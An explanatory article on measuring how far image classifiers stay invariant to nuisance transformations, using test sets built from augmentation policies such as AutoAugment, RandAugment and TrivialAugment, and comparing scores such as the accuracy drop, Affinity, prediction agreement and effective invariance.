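# Testing image classifiers for invariance with augmentation-transformed test sets

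## What it means for a classifier to ignore a change in the image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "cat" or "golf ball". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts their numerical settings (weights) using a large collection of labelled pictures. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures in a separate test set that it labels correctly. This accuracy is for ordinary, unedited photographs. To find out how the classifier behaves when those photographs look somewhat different, a tester can alter them, keep their labels and run the classifier again. The alterations can come from a recipe first built for training, such as AutoAugment, which picks image operations at random. The altered pictures and their old labels form a transformed test set, and testers treat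 the scores on it as evidence about a property called invariance.

Shifting a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left, tilting it by ten degrees and making its colours warmer changes nearly every pixel value. The picture still shows a dog, so a classifier for telling dogs from cats should return the same label as before. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) use reflection as an example in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, since it changes the picture but not whether it contains a dog or a cat. A nuisance transformation is a change to the image that does not alter the correct label for the task at hand.

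*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that crops, rotations, blurring and colour changes generally don't affect the label in classification. The object must still be in the picture, as *Augmented Equivariant Attention Networks for Microscopy Image Reconstruction* (2020) points out. Other tasks differ: a program that draws a box around a dog has to move the box when the dog moves. Nuisance transformations also include changes that are hard to make with image-editing software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists snow, lighting, season and clutter among the changes that a pedestrian classifier might have to tolerate.

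### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the classifier, x for a picture and T for a transformation. The classifier is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every picture x. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, extend the definition to a stated set of transformations t₁, …, tₘ by requiring f(t₁(x)) = f(t₂(x)) = … = f(tₘ(x)) for every x. If the set includes the transformation that does nothing, this amounts to the first equation holding for each member of the set.

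Invariance is a special case of equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation T if its output changes in a predictable way when the input changes, so that f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for some matching transformation T′ of the output. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) gives the example of a detector that moves its predicted box 5 pixels to the right when the object moves 5 pixels to the right. Invariance is the case in which T′ does nothing. The label "dog" has no position or angle, so a classifier's final answer should be invariant. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) defines equivariance more narrowly, with the same transformation on both sides of the equation, which Quiroga and colleagues call same-equivariance.

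A network can have one of these two properties without the other. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the picture, so when a dog moves in the picture, the pattern it produces in the network's internal maps moves too. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that an untrained network of this type, ResNet18, was equivariant to translation but not invariant to it.

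Exact invariance is usually too strict a requirement. *Intrinsic Image Decomposition using Paradigms* (2020) points out that rotating, scaling or cropping a real image almost always loses or gains information at the border, so the exact mathematics of symmetry does not quite apply. Turning a camera slightly has the same effect, since part of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new part enters on the other. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (Eikenberry, Liu and Lee, 2025) gives a different reason for networks that turn images into lists of numbers. If a transformation can turn one image in the data into another, an exactly invariant network must give both images the same list, so it can no longer tell them apart.

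Testers therefore usually work with approximate invariance. The term has two meanings, and people do not always say which they mean. In the first, the classifier's output stays exactly the same for most images and most transformations in the set. In the second, the output may change a little each time, and the tester measures the average difference.

### Data augmentation and distribution shift

Developers commonly try to achieve invariance through data augmentation, which means training the network on altered copies of the training pictures with the labels unchanged. The popular "random resized crop" cuts out a random 8% to 100% of the picture's area and stretches it to a standard size. In experiments by Bouchacourt and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this raised ResNet18's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 63.49% to 70.05%. Augmentation can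 therefore be useful even when invariance is not itself a goal. But developers also hope, as Modas (2022) puts it in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, that the classifier becomes invariant to some extent to the transformations used in training.

Invariance testing is part of a wider concern about distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it has to classify later. A camera can cause such a shift by adding blur or a colour cast, and benchmarks of common corruptions imitate these degradations. An unusual background can also cause one; Modas mentions a fish on grass that a network labels "rabbit". He also notes that classifiers can struggle with new, unedited photographs collected in the same way as the training set. A transformed test set produces one artificial kind of distribution shift, so invariance to that shift is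 a narrower property than coping with distribution shift in general.

### Stable answers, correct answers and attacks

A classifier is invariant to a change in the image if its output stays the same, whether or not that output is correct. A program that returns "dog" for every picture is therefore invariant to every change, though it is useless as a classifier. Similarly, if a classifier labels a photo of a dog "wolf" both before and after the photo is tilted, it is invariant to the tilt for that photo.

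Kvinge and colleagues rotated images in steps of 45 degrees and compared networks by how much their output probabilities changed. Networks with random, untrained weights were far more invariant than trained ones, including those designed for rotations. They suggest this is probably because an untrained network is insensitive to its input in general.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can also differ in invariance. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, scored classifiers by the smallest geometric transformation that changes the predicted label, so a higher score means more invariance. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and a classifier based on a fixed mathematical transform (the scattering transform) had 0.8%. For translation, the convolutional network scored 1.7 and the scattering classifier 2.1. On small colour photographs, adding a third layer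 to a convolutional network lowered the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly increased the invariance score.

Robustness to adversarial perturbations is another distinct property. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often invisible to a person, that an attacker computes to alter the classifier's answer on a particular picture x. The attacker usually looks for the pattern δ that maximizes the classifier's loss (the error measure used in training) on x + δ while keeping the size of δ under a bound. Any pattern of pixel changes within the bound is allowed, however unnatural. A nuisance transformation such as a large tilt, by contrast, can be plainly visible, and a tester who draws the angle at random chooses it without reference to the classifier.

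In a middle case, an adversary picks the worst transformation from a fixed set of ordinary ones. Fawzi and Frossard do this with combinations of shift, rotation and scaling. The question "how often does the answer change?" therefore has at least two meanings, because the transformation can be random or the worst available, and the two rates can differ a lot.

### What one has to name before saying "invariant"

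In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the visible frame of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by between 1 and 9 pixels, much as a slight turn of the camera would. They checked whether DINOv2, a large vision model that learns from unlabelled pictures, still predicted the same class. They also checked whether the model's internal features, the list of numbers it computes before choosing a class, had changed by a meaningful amount. To do this, they used the features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether the shifted photograph led to the same match as the original.

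| Shift size (pixels) | Same class, random shift | Same class, worst shift | Same match, random shift | Same match, worst shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 84.77% | 62.42% |
| 3 | 96.66% | 88.50% | 79.26% | 40.74% |
| 5 | 96.21% | 86.26% | 76.62% | 32.68% |
| 9 | 95.87% | 84.16% | 74.79% | 26.91% |

The claim that a classifier is invariant has no definite meaning until someone specifies the set of transformations, their strength and the output being compared. For example, DINOv2 is invariant to small shifts anywhere from 27% to 98% of the time, depending on what "invariant to small shifts" means.

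The set of transformations must be specified more precisely than by a word like "shift" or "rotation". Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a network designed to guarantee invariance to cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the right reappears on the left. In a realistic one-pixel shift, that column is lost. For about one photograph in ten, at least one such shift changed the matching picture.

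Combinations of transformations also need separate attention. If f(T(x)) = f(x) holds for every possible picture and for both T₁ and T₂, then it holds when the two are applied in succession, because f(T₂(T₁(x))) = f(T₁(x)) = f(x). But the first equality applies the equation to T₁(x), an already altered picture. A network that handles rotated photographs and shifted photographs may not handle photographs that are both rotated and shifted, and Eikenberry and colleagues warn that training for the two separately will not generally make a network invariant to the combination. Augmentation policies, which are rules for randomly choosing operations and their strengths, often apply several operations in succession.

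A transformation's strength, or magnitude, is the angle of a rotation or the number of pixels in a shift. Bouchacourt and colleagues define invariance to a transformation at a specific magnitude. This seems right, since a single yes or no for rotation would treat 2 degrees and 180 degrees as the same change.

The main outputs that could be required to stay the same are the predicted class, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to all the classes, and the internal features. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, require unchanged probabilities. By that standard, a classifier that goes from 95% "dog" to 55% "dog" has failed, though its predicted class is the same. Identical features guarantee identical probabilities, as long as the rest of the network sees only the features, and identical probabilities guarantee an identical class,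 but neither guarantee holds in reverse. Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network can be invariant as a whole when neither its feature-computing part nor its final part is. This happened in their untrained networks, whose probabilities were steady while their features varied more than those of trained networks.

### From accuracy to invariance

One could test for invariance by comparing a classifier's outputs directly, but researchers have mostly not done so. *ML4ML* (2021) reports that earlier work measured invariance mainly with formulas based on accuracy, and Quiroga and colleagues call such measures indirect. In 2015, Fawzi and Frossard already listed accuracy on transformed datasets as an existing approach and complained that building the datasets was laborious.

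Eikenberry and colleagues argue that, for their purpose, accuracy is a better test of invariance than the distance between features. Two pictures of the same class can have features that are far apart anyway, so the distance between a picture and its rotated copy is hard to interpret. Accuracy shows whether the rotated copy still falls on the right side of the classifier's boundaries between classes. They trained a small classifier on features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, using unaltered photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on altered ones. It scored 98.58% on the originals, 98.10% on crops, 71.22% on rotations by arbitrary angles and 58.22% on noisy pictures. From the crop result they conclude that DINO is already close to invariant to crops, which were central to its training. When they added a small network trained to undo the effect of rotation on the features, accuracy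 on rotated pictures rose to 94.74%. They take this as evidence of approximate rotation invariance.

A classifier is judged invariant to the transformations if its accuracy holds on the transformed images, and not invariant if its accuracy falls. This simple form of the inference relies on four premises.

1. The score measures sameness of answers. Accuracy compares each answer with a label, whereas invariance concerns a comparison between two answers, one for the original picture and one for its altered copy.
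2. The labels survive the transformation. After the shift, the tilt and the recolouring, "dog" must still be the right answer for the picture, or the test penalises a classifier for noticing a real difference.
3. Success does not merely reflect practice on the same operations. A network that saw thousands of tilted dogs in training may do well on tilted dogs and nothing else; as Modas observes, practice on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not be enough for larger ones.
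4. The operations stand for the changes one cares about. Someone who wants a classifier to work in snow or at dusk needs a reason to think that computed tilts and colour changes are informative about snow and dusk.

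## How an augmentation policy is turned into a test set

Altering a whole test set requires a rule for choosing the alterations. Augmentation policies are convenient for this because researchers have already published several in full. The best known come from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018), which observed that people still designed augmentation by hand and that the usual ImageNet recipe had barely changed since 2012. It proposed searching for better policies automatically. No standard AutoAugment test set seems to exist, so each study that tests with these policies builds its own.

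### How AutoAugment finds a policy

The search chooses from 16 image operations. The ranges below are for pictures of 331 by 331 pixels.

| Operation | Effect | Range of magnitudes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShearX, ShearY | slants the picture along one axis | rate of −0.3 to 0.3 |
| TranslateX, TranslateY | shifts the picture | −150 to 150 pixels |
| Rotate | turns the picture | −30 to 30 degrees |
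| AutoContrast | makes the darkest pixel black and the lightest white | none |
| Invert | turns the picture into its negative | none |
| Equalize | evens out the spread of brightness levels | none |
| Solarize | inverts only the pixels above a threshold | threshold of 0 to 256 |
| Posterize | stores each pixel with fewer bits | 4 to 8 bits |
| Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness | weakens or strengthens that quality | 0.1 to 1.9, where 1 is the original |
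| Cutout | covers a random square with grey | side of 0 to 60 pixels |
| SamplePairing | blends in a second picture | weight of 0 to 0.4 |

Each of the 16 operations has a magnitude, with 10 evenly spaced possible values, and a probability that the code applies it, with 11 possible values from 0 to 1. A sub-policy is two such operations in a fixed order, so there are (16 × 10 × 11)², or about 3.1 million, possible sub-policies. During the search, a policy consists of five sub-policies, which gives roughly 2.9 × 10³² possible policies.

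There are too many possible policies to try them all, so a small neural network called the controller proposes which ones to test. For each policy, it chooses an operation, a magnitude and a probability for each of ten places, making 30 choices in total. A second network, the child model, then trains from scratch on images altered by that policy. The child model's accuracy on separate validation images is the reward, which a reinforcement learning algorithm uses to make the controller propose high-scoring policies more often. The controller sampled about 15,000 policies for each dataset.

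To save computing time, Cubuk and colleagues trained small child models on only 4,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes), 1,000 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 6,000 from 120 classes for ImageNet. At the end, they merged the five best policies for each dataset into a final policy of 25 sub-policies.

### What the published policies contain

Each final policy has 50 slots for operations. The table shows how many of them hold a geometric operation (a shift, rotation or shear). The last column, calculated from the published probabilities, gives the share of images that would receive at least one geometric change.

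| Policy | Geometric places | Colour, tone and sharpness places | Pictures with a geometric change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 18% |
| SVHN | 23 | 27 | 63% |
| ImageNet | 7 | 43 | 17% |

AutoAugment's ImageNet policy covers a narrow range of transformations. Five of its 25 sub-policies exactly repeat others, leaving 20 distinct ones. Of the 50 operations in the sub-policies, 17 are Equalize and none are Brightness. The only geometric operations are six rotations and one shear. Because the policy never shifts an image, a classifier could do very well on a test set made with it and still be sensitive to small shifts.

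These proportions reflect the reward, which was validation accuracy after training. The reward did not directly measure how realistic the pictures were or how well they covered the nuisances a classifier will meet. Transformations that raise accuracy can also match real variation. Cubuk and colleagues say the SVHN policy has many shears because house numbers often look slanted in the photographs, and many inversions because a digit's own colour matters less than its contrast with the background.

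But an operation can help training without producing realistic pictures. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) studied TrivialAugment combined with the usual flips and crops. TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each picture. Accuracy fell when they replaced every training picture with a single altered copy, and they conclude that the altered pictures are inconsistent with the real data. When they instead kept altering the pictures in new ways throughout training, the same policy helped a network with 50,000 real pictures about as much as 100,000 more would have.

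Other searches have used other rewards. According to Müller and Hutter in *TrivialAugment*, Fast AutoAugment looks for alterations on which a network trained on unaltered pictures still scores well, while Adversarial AutoAugment looks for alterations that lower accuracy on the training pictures. A test set built from a Fast AutoAugment policy should therefore be fairly easy for an ordinary classifier, and one built from an Adversarial AutoAugment policy should be hard. A small accuracy drop on a Fast AutoAugment set is partly due to how the search chose the policy.

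### Building the set

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, give the construction in one line. If D is a set of pictures x with labels y, and a is a random augmentation, the transformed set is

D′ = {(a(x), y) : (x, y) in D},

with a applied once to each picture. For an AutoAugment policy, this comes to five steps.

1. Choose the policy and record every operation, probability and magnitude in it.
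2. For each test picture, draw one sub-policy at random, with equal chances for all 25. For each of its two operations, decide at random, with the stated probability, whether to apply it. If the operation has a direction, such as clockwise or anticlockwise, draw that too.
3. Apply the operations to ordinary pixel values between 0 and 255, before normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values that most networks expect. Solarize's threshold and Posterize's bit count make no sense on normalised values.
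4. Keep the original label, on the assumption that it is still right.
5. Either save the altered pictures as a fixed set, or repeat the draw several times and average the scores.

It is also worth saving a log of what happened to each picture, since without one the tester can't break the result down later.

Freezing the set means that every classifier faces exactly the same pictures, which makes comparisons fair. It also ties the score to one random seed, the number that starts the random generator. The size of this effect is easy to bound. Suppose that picture i gets the right answer in a fraction qᵢ of all possible draws, and that the set has n pictures. Between seeds, the accuracy then has a standard deviation of

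√(Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / n,

which is never more than 1/(2√n). For 5,000 pictures, the size of the validation set that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, this is at most 0.7 percentage points, and for 50,000 pictures it is at most 0.2. Averaging over k independent draws divides it by √k.

The seed has little effect on overall accuracy on a large set, but it has much more effect on the accuracy for a single sub-policy. With 5,000 pictures and 25 sub-policies, each sub-policy gets about 200 pictures, and the standard deviation of its accuracy can reach 3.5 points. Several draws are therefore worthwhile if the tester wants to compare operations.

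### Settings that change the score

Two testers can get different images from the same published policy, partly because they may interpret its magnitude settings differently. AutoAugment's published policies use settings from 0 to 9. If these ten settings are evenly spaced from 0 to 30 degrees, "Rotate, 9" means 30 degrees. If the code treats 9 as nine tenths of the maximum, it means 27 degrees. Müller and Hutter use settings from 0 to 30, and on such a scale a 9 would mean 9 degrees if the maximum were still 30 degrees. A report should therefore give angles, pixels and thresholds as well as settings.

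The effect of a magnitude given in pixels also depends on image resolution. A shift of 150 pixels moves a 331-pixel-wide image by 45% of its width and a 224-pixel-wide image by 67%, and it would push a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image out of the frame. Rotations and shears don't have this problem, because a given angle or shear rate has the same effect at any image size.

Rotating a square picture also leaves empty triangles at the corners, which the code has to fill, for example with black, mid-grey or a copy of the nearest edge. A classifier may react to large black triangles as well as to the tilt. One way to test this is to paint the same triangles on upright pictures and measure how much accuracy falls. Interpolation, which computes the new pixels from the old ones, also changes more than the picture's angle. Copying the nearest old pixel makes slanted edges jagged, and averaging several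 neighbours blurs them slightly.

Cropping before or after the other operations can hide or expose these effects. On CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues applied random flips and crops first, then the AutoAugment policy. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined other operations with crops on the same dataset, they cropped afterwards. Cropping the centre of a picture after rotating it removes part of the empty corners, whereas cropping first leaves them all in. The order also matters for Equalize and AutoContrast, which base their adjustment on all the pixels in the picture, so a bright sky outside the crop affects the result only if the crop comes second.

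No study seems to have measured how much each of these choices changes the score on a policy-transformed test set. In training, at least, published descriptions aren't always enough to reproduce a result. Müller and Hutter tried several changes to their set-up but could not reach the published scores of RandAugment, another simple policy, on CIFAR or on SVHN's core set.

### Unchanged pictures dilute the drop

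Each operation is applied with a set probability, so the policy leaves some pictures unchanged. One sub-policy in the published ImageNet policy applies Rotate with probability 0.4 and magnitude 9, then Equalize with probability 0.6. The chance that neither is applied is (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, so 24% of the pictures that draw this sub-policy are unchanged.

Suppose the policy leaves 24% of the pictures unchanged, and a classifier's accuracy is 90% on clean pictures and 70% on changed ones. The measured accuracy is then 0.24 × 90% + 0.76 × 70% = 74.8%. This is a drop of 15.2 points, although accuracy on the changed pictures drops by 20 points. In general, if a share u of the pictures is unchanged, and these are no easier or harder than the rest, the measured drop is (1 − u) times the drop on changed pictures.

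The 70% is itself an average over different changes. The invented accuracies below would produce exactly these totals.

| What happened to the picture | Share of pictures | Accuracy | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24% | 90% | 21.6 points |
| Equalize only | 36% | 80% | 28.8 points |
| Rotate only | 16% | 70% | 11.2 points |
| Both | 24% | 55% | 13.2 points |
| All pictures | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8 points |

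In this example, the classifier loses 35 points when the two operations occur together, which can't be inferred from a drop of 15.2 points. A second classifier could reach the same 74.8% with the opposite weakness, handling rotation well and Equalize badly.

Across all 25 ImageNet sub-policies, the published probabilities leave about 15% of pictures unchanged, so a 20-point drop on the changed pictures would appear as a 17-point drop over the whole test set. The effect is diluted further because some operations barely change a picture at their published settings. If the code follows the published ranges, Posterize at setting 8 keeps at least 7 of a pixel's 8 bits, and Color at setting 4 leaves the picture close to the original.

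Real measurements show the same effect. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues took a network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and rotated validation images by 60 degrees, with a probability ranging from 10% to 90%. The change in accuracy, which they call Affinity, worsened linearly as the probability rose. In another of their tests, a 45-degree rotation applied with 50% probability lowered accuracy by more than 15 points. Since half of the images stayed upright, accuracy on the rotated half must have fallen by more than about 30 points. Training with this same rotation raised accuracy on clean test images by over 2 points, so an operation can be useful for training even if an ordinary classifier handles it very badly.

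Unchanged pictures dilute the pooled accuracy figure, so a tester should also report the share of unchanged pictures and the accuracy for each operation and magnitude. Setting every probability to 1 removes most of the dilution, but the test set then no longer follows AutoAugment's own mixture.

### RandAugment and TrivialAugment as generators

Some later policies have far fewer parameters. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) dropped the learned probabilities and the separate search. For each picture, it draws N operations from a list of 14 with equal probability and applies them all at one shared magnitude M. M ranges from 0 to 10, though some of the paper's experiments went up to 30. One of the 14 operations leaves the picture unchanged, so 1 picture in 14 is untouched when N = 1, and 1 in 196 when N = 2.

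M is attractive for testing because it appears to control how strong the transformations are. The tester can build a set at each of several magnitudes and plot accuracy against M, which is more informative than a single pooled accuracy. *Geometric Robustness of Deep Networks* (2017) is a precedent for this kind of curve. It draws random geometric transformations at a fixed distance from "no change", counts the misclassified pictures, and repeats at larger distances.

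M is a less reliable measure of strength for colour operations. RandAugment follows AutoAugment's linear scale, and AutoAugment's range for Contrast, Color, Brightness and Sharpness runs from 0.1 to 1.9, where 1 leaves the picture unchanged. Taken literally, M = 0 then gives a nearly grey picture for Contrast, M = 5 changes nothing and M = 10 strengthens the contrast. These four operations are mildest in the middle of the scale, while rotation gets steadily stronger, so a curve plotted against M would mix the two patterns. A tester can avoid this by defining the strength of these four operations as the distance from 1, in either direction.

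For each image, TrivialAugment draws one operation uniformly at random and a strength from the settings 0 to 30. Müller and Hutter point out that this makes the augmented dataset an average of the datasets that the individual operations would produce. Apart from random variation, the pooled accuracy is likewise the unweighted average of the accuracies for each operation, which makes it easy to interpret.

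| Generator | Operations per picture | Strength | Pictures untouched by design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment, ImageNet policy | 0 to 2 | fixed for each place in the policy | about 15% |
| RandAugment, N = 2 | 2 draws from 14 | one M for all | about 0.5% |
| TrivialAugment with RandAugment's list | 1 draw from 14 | random for each picture | about 7% |

TrivialAugment never combines operations (apart from any flips and crops that the tester adds), so it can't test how a classifier handles pictures that are both rotated and recoloured. It also chooses strengths at random, so the average accuracy mixes results for mild and severe changes. The tester can separate them using the log, but 14 operations at 31 strengths make 434 combinations, and a test set of 5,000 pictures has only about 12 for each. RandAugment seems better for measuring how accuracy falls as the changes get stronger,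 and TrivialAugment for comparing operations. AutoAugment makes more sense for testing the particular mixture that a developer trained with.

### How published studies have built their sets

Few studies have tested classifiers on the output of a complete policy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did so with the CIFAR-10 AutoAugment policy and with RandAugment, passing each validation image through the policy once. But most of their 204 augmentations for CIFAR-10 and 223 for ImageNet were single operations. They wanted to explain why augmentation helps training, and they treated the drop in accuracy as a measure of how far the altered images lie from what the network had learned.

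Bouchacourt and colleagues extended a publicly available reimplementation of AutoAugment. They pooled the operations from the ImageNet and SVHN policies, added zooming, and discarded the learned probabilities. They measured the similarity between pairs of pictures instead of accuracy.

In other invariance tests, researchers choose the transformations by hand instead of using an augmentation policy. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) uses three fixed rotation angles and a conversion to greyscale, and compares the predictions before and after each. Zhou and colleagues altered training pictures of handwritten characters by rotating them, changing the brightness of the background, or thickening and thinning the strokes, then applied newly sampled transformations of the same kinds to held-out test pictures. They could match the test transformations to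 those in the training data because they had added both themselves. As they note, nobody knows the distribution of nuisance transformations in advance for most real datasets.

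## Which score to compute, and what each one measures

Running a classifier on a test set and on its transformed version produces two lists of predictions. These lists can yield several scores, and two classifiers that match on one score can differ widely on another. For image i, let yᵢ be the correct label, ŷᵢ the predicted class for the original, and ŷᵢ′ the predicted class for the transformed copy. Let n be the number of images.

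### Accuracy before and after

Accuracy on the transformed set is the share of altered copies that the classifier labels correctly:

A′ = (number of pictures with ŷᵢ′ = yᵢ) / n.

On its own, A′ mixes the classifier's general ability with its sensitivity to the alterations. An A′ of 75% could belong to a classifier that scores 76% on the originals or to one that scores 95%. Testers therefore compare it with clean accuracy, A = (number of pictures with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / n, either by subtraction or by division:

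accuracy drop = A − A′

accuracy ratio = A′ / A.

The drop and the ratio can give different answers about which of two classifiers is more sensitive. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and another's falls from 50% to 41%. The second has the smaller drop, 9 points against 10, but it keeps only 82% of its accuracy while the first keeps 89%.

The accuracy of random guessing also limits how far a classifier's accuracy can fall. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives 10%. A classifier that starts at 30% reaches that level after losing 20 points, whereas one that starts at 95% can lose 85, so a weak classifier can show a small drop without being invariant. Deng, Gould and Zheng, in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, consider the accuracy drop useful for a single model but of limited value for comparing several.

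### Affinity, or the accuracy drop with its sign reversed

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues do the same subtraction in the opposite order and call the result Affinity:

Affinity = A(m, D′) − A(m, D).

Here m is a model trained on clean data, D is a clean validation set, D′ is D with the augmentation applied once to each image, and A(m, D) is the accuracy of m on D. An accuracy drop of 15 points is an Affinity of −15 points. "Clean" is used slightly loosely for ImageNet, where the baseline model was still trained with random crops.

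The Affinity paper uses its score to study the augmentation rather than the model, and acknowledges that other researchers had already used the same number to measure a model's robustness. An Affinity near zero means the altered pictures are close to what the model learned from, and a strongly negative one means they are far from it.

Affinity changes only when a shift in the data affects the model's accuracy, as their toy example shows. Two classes form two clouds of points on a plane, and the model separates them with a line. Affinity stays the same if both clouds slide along the line, because every point remains on its own side, but it changes if they slide across the line. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, changes in both cases.

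The drop in accuracy depends on both the model and the augmentation, so it can be used to measure either one, depending on which the researcher varies. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used one network design for all their CIFAR-10 augmentations and another for all their ImageNet ones, so the differences within each dataset reflect the augmentations. A tester who runs twenty classifiers on one transformed test set can attribute the differences to the classifiers. With only one classifier and one policy, a tester can't tell whether the policy is harsh or the classifier is fragile.

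The definition also requires a model that trained on clean data, which rules out most finished classifiers.

### Counting the answers that change

The accuracy drop is a net figure. It subtracts the right answers gained from the right answers lost, and so can hide a lot of movement in both directions. Prediction agreement measures the movement directly:

agreement = (number of pictures with ŷᵢ′ = ŷᵢ) / n.

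Consider two invented models, each tested on 1,000 pictures. Both classify 900 originals and 850 altered copies correctly. For Model A, the transformation turns 50 right answers wrong and changes nothing else. For Model B, it turns 130 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right. (A transformation can correct an answer, for example if Equalize brings out an object in a dark photograph.)

| | Model A | Model B |
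| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before and after | 850 | 770 |
| Right before, wrong after | 50 | 130 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong before and after | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Prediction agreement | 95% | 77% to 79% |

Model B's agreement is a range because the 20 pictures it gets wrong both times may or may not receive the same wrong label. At most 770 + 20 = 790 answers stay the same. Model B changes its answer at least four times as often as Model A, but neither the drop nor the ratio shows this.

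The ratio is especially easy to misread as the share of right answers that stay right after the transformation. For Model A, the two are equal, at 850/900, or 94.4%. For Model B, the share is 770/900, or 85.6%, but the ratio is still 94.4% because 80 wrong answers became right.

Let b be the share of pictures that go from right to wrong and r the share that go from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is b − r, and agreement is at most 1 − b − r, so agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the size of the drop. If A and A′ are the accuracies before and after the transformation, at least A + A′ − 1 of the pictures must be right both times, so agreement is at least that high. With accuracies of 90% and 85%, agreement therefore lies between 75% and 95%.

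A large drop in accuracy from the original test set to the transformed one proves that many of the classifier's answers changed, but many can also change when the drop is small, unless both accuracies are high. If accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, between 95% and 99% of the answers must have stayed the same. If it falls from 60% to 55%, that share can be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so on a hard test set it is better to count the changed answers directly.

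The hidden movement also affects how precisely the tester knows the drop. Give each picture a value dᵢ of 1 if its answer goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy drop is the average of these values. Their average is b − r and the average of their squares is b + r, so the standard error of the drop, the typical error from having only n pictures, is

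√[((b + r) − (b − r)²) / n].

For Model A, the standard error of the drop is √[(0.05 − 0.0025) / 1000], or about 0.7 percentage points. For Model B, it is √[(0.21 − 0.0025) / 1000], or about 1.4 points. The approximate 95% interval for the drop is 3.6 to 6.4 points for Model A and 2.2 to 7.8 points for Model B.

This calculation is paired because it matches each altered copy with its original. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pictures gives about 1.5 points for both models, more than double the correct figure for Model A. A tester who keeps only the two totals cannot do the paired calculation. If each picture has several random draws, the tester should average dᵢ within each picture first, since copies of the same picture are not independent.

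Testers can compute agreement on unlabeled images, but without labels they can't tell whether a stable prediction is right or wrong. Agreement also counts every change of class equally. On ImageNet, where many of the classes are dog breeds, a switch between two similar terriers lowers the score as much as a switch from a terrier to a golf ball.

### Probabilities and confidence

A classifier's probabilities can move a long way without changing the predicted class, and they can move very little and still change it. To measure the movement itself, testers compute a distance between the two sets of probabilities. A common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p holds the probabilities for the original, q those for the altered copy, and m = (p + q)/2 is their average, then

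JS(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ),

where k runs over the classes. JS is zero when the two sets are identical and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Some researchers use KL divergence or the ordinary straight-line distance between p and q instead.

If a classifier has only two classes, "dog" and "cat", and its probability for "dog" falls from 95% to 55%, JS is about 0.12, although the answer is still "dog". A fall from 52% to 48% changes the answer to "cat", but JS is only about 0.0008. The average divergence can therefore be low even when many answers change, as long as the original probabilities for those pictures were close to 50%.

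Deng and colleagues object to divergence on these grounds and propose effective invariance (EI), which depends on both the predicted class and the confidence, meaning the highest probability:

EI = √(max p × max q) if both predictions name the same class, and 0 otherwise.

The classifier's score is the average of its scores on all the test pictures. In the dog and cat example, the fall from 95% to 55% gives a score of √(0.95 × 0.55), or 0.72, and the fall from 52% to 48% gives 0. In preliminary tests, the ordinary average of the two confidences worked about as well as the square root of their product.

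Four invented cases, each with four classes, support the definition. In case (a), the classifier predicts the same class twice with high confidence, and in case (b) it does so with low confidence. EI is 0.630 for (a) and 0.112 for (b), so it ranks (a) as more invariant. JS is 0.076 for (a) and 0.019 for (b), which gives the opposite ranking because a lower JS means more invariance. In cases (c) and (d), the predicted class changes, so EI is 0. But in (d) all the probabilities are low and similar, and JS is small enough to suggest high invariance.

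The value of 0.112 doesn't fit the published formula. With four classes, the highest probability is at least 0.25, so EI can't be lower than 0.25 when the predicted classes agree. The printed number may be the product without the square root, in which case EI for case (b) would be about 0.33. Case (a) still ranks higher, so the error doesn't change the argument.

Case (d) is a good argument against relying on divergence alone. The comparison of (a) and (b) is less convincing. Deng and colleagues call the JS ranking incorrect, but the probabilities changed less in (b) than in (a), so (b) is more invariant under the usual definition of invariance as an unchanged output. EI ranks them the other way because it also depends on confidence. A classifier that assigns a picture exactly the same probabilities before and after the transformation, with a maximum of 40%, is perfectly invariant for that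 picture but gets an EI of 0.4.

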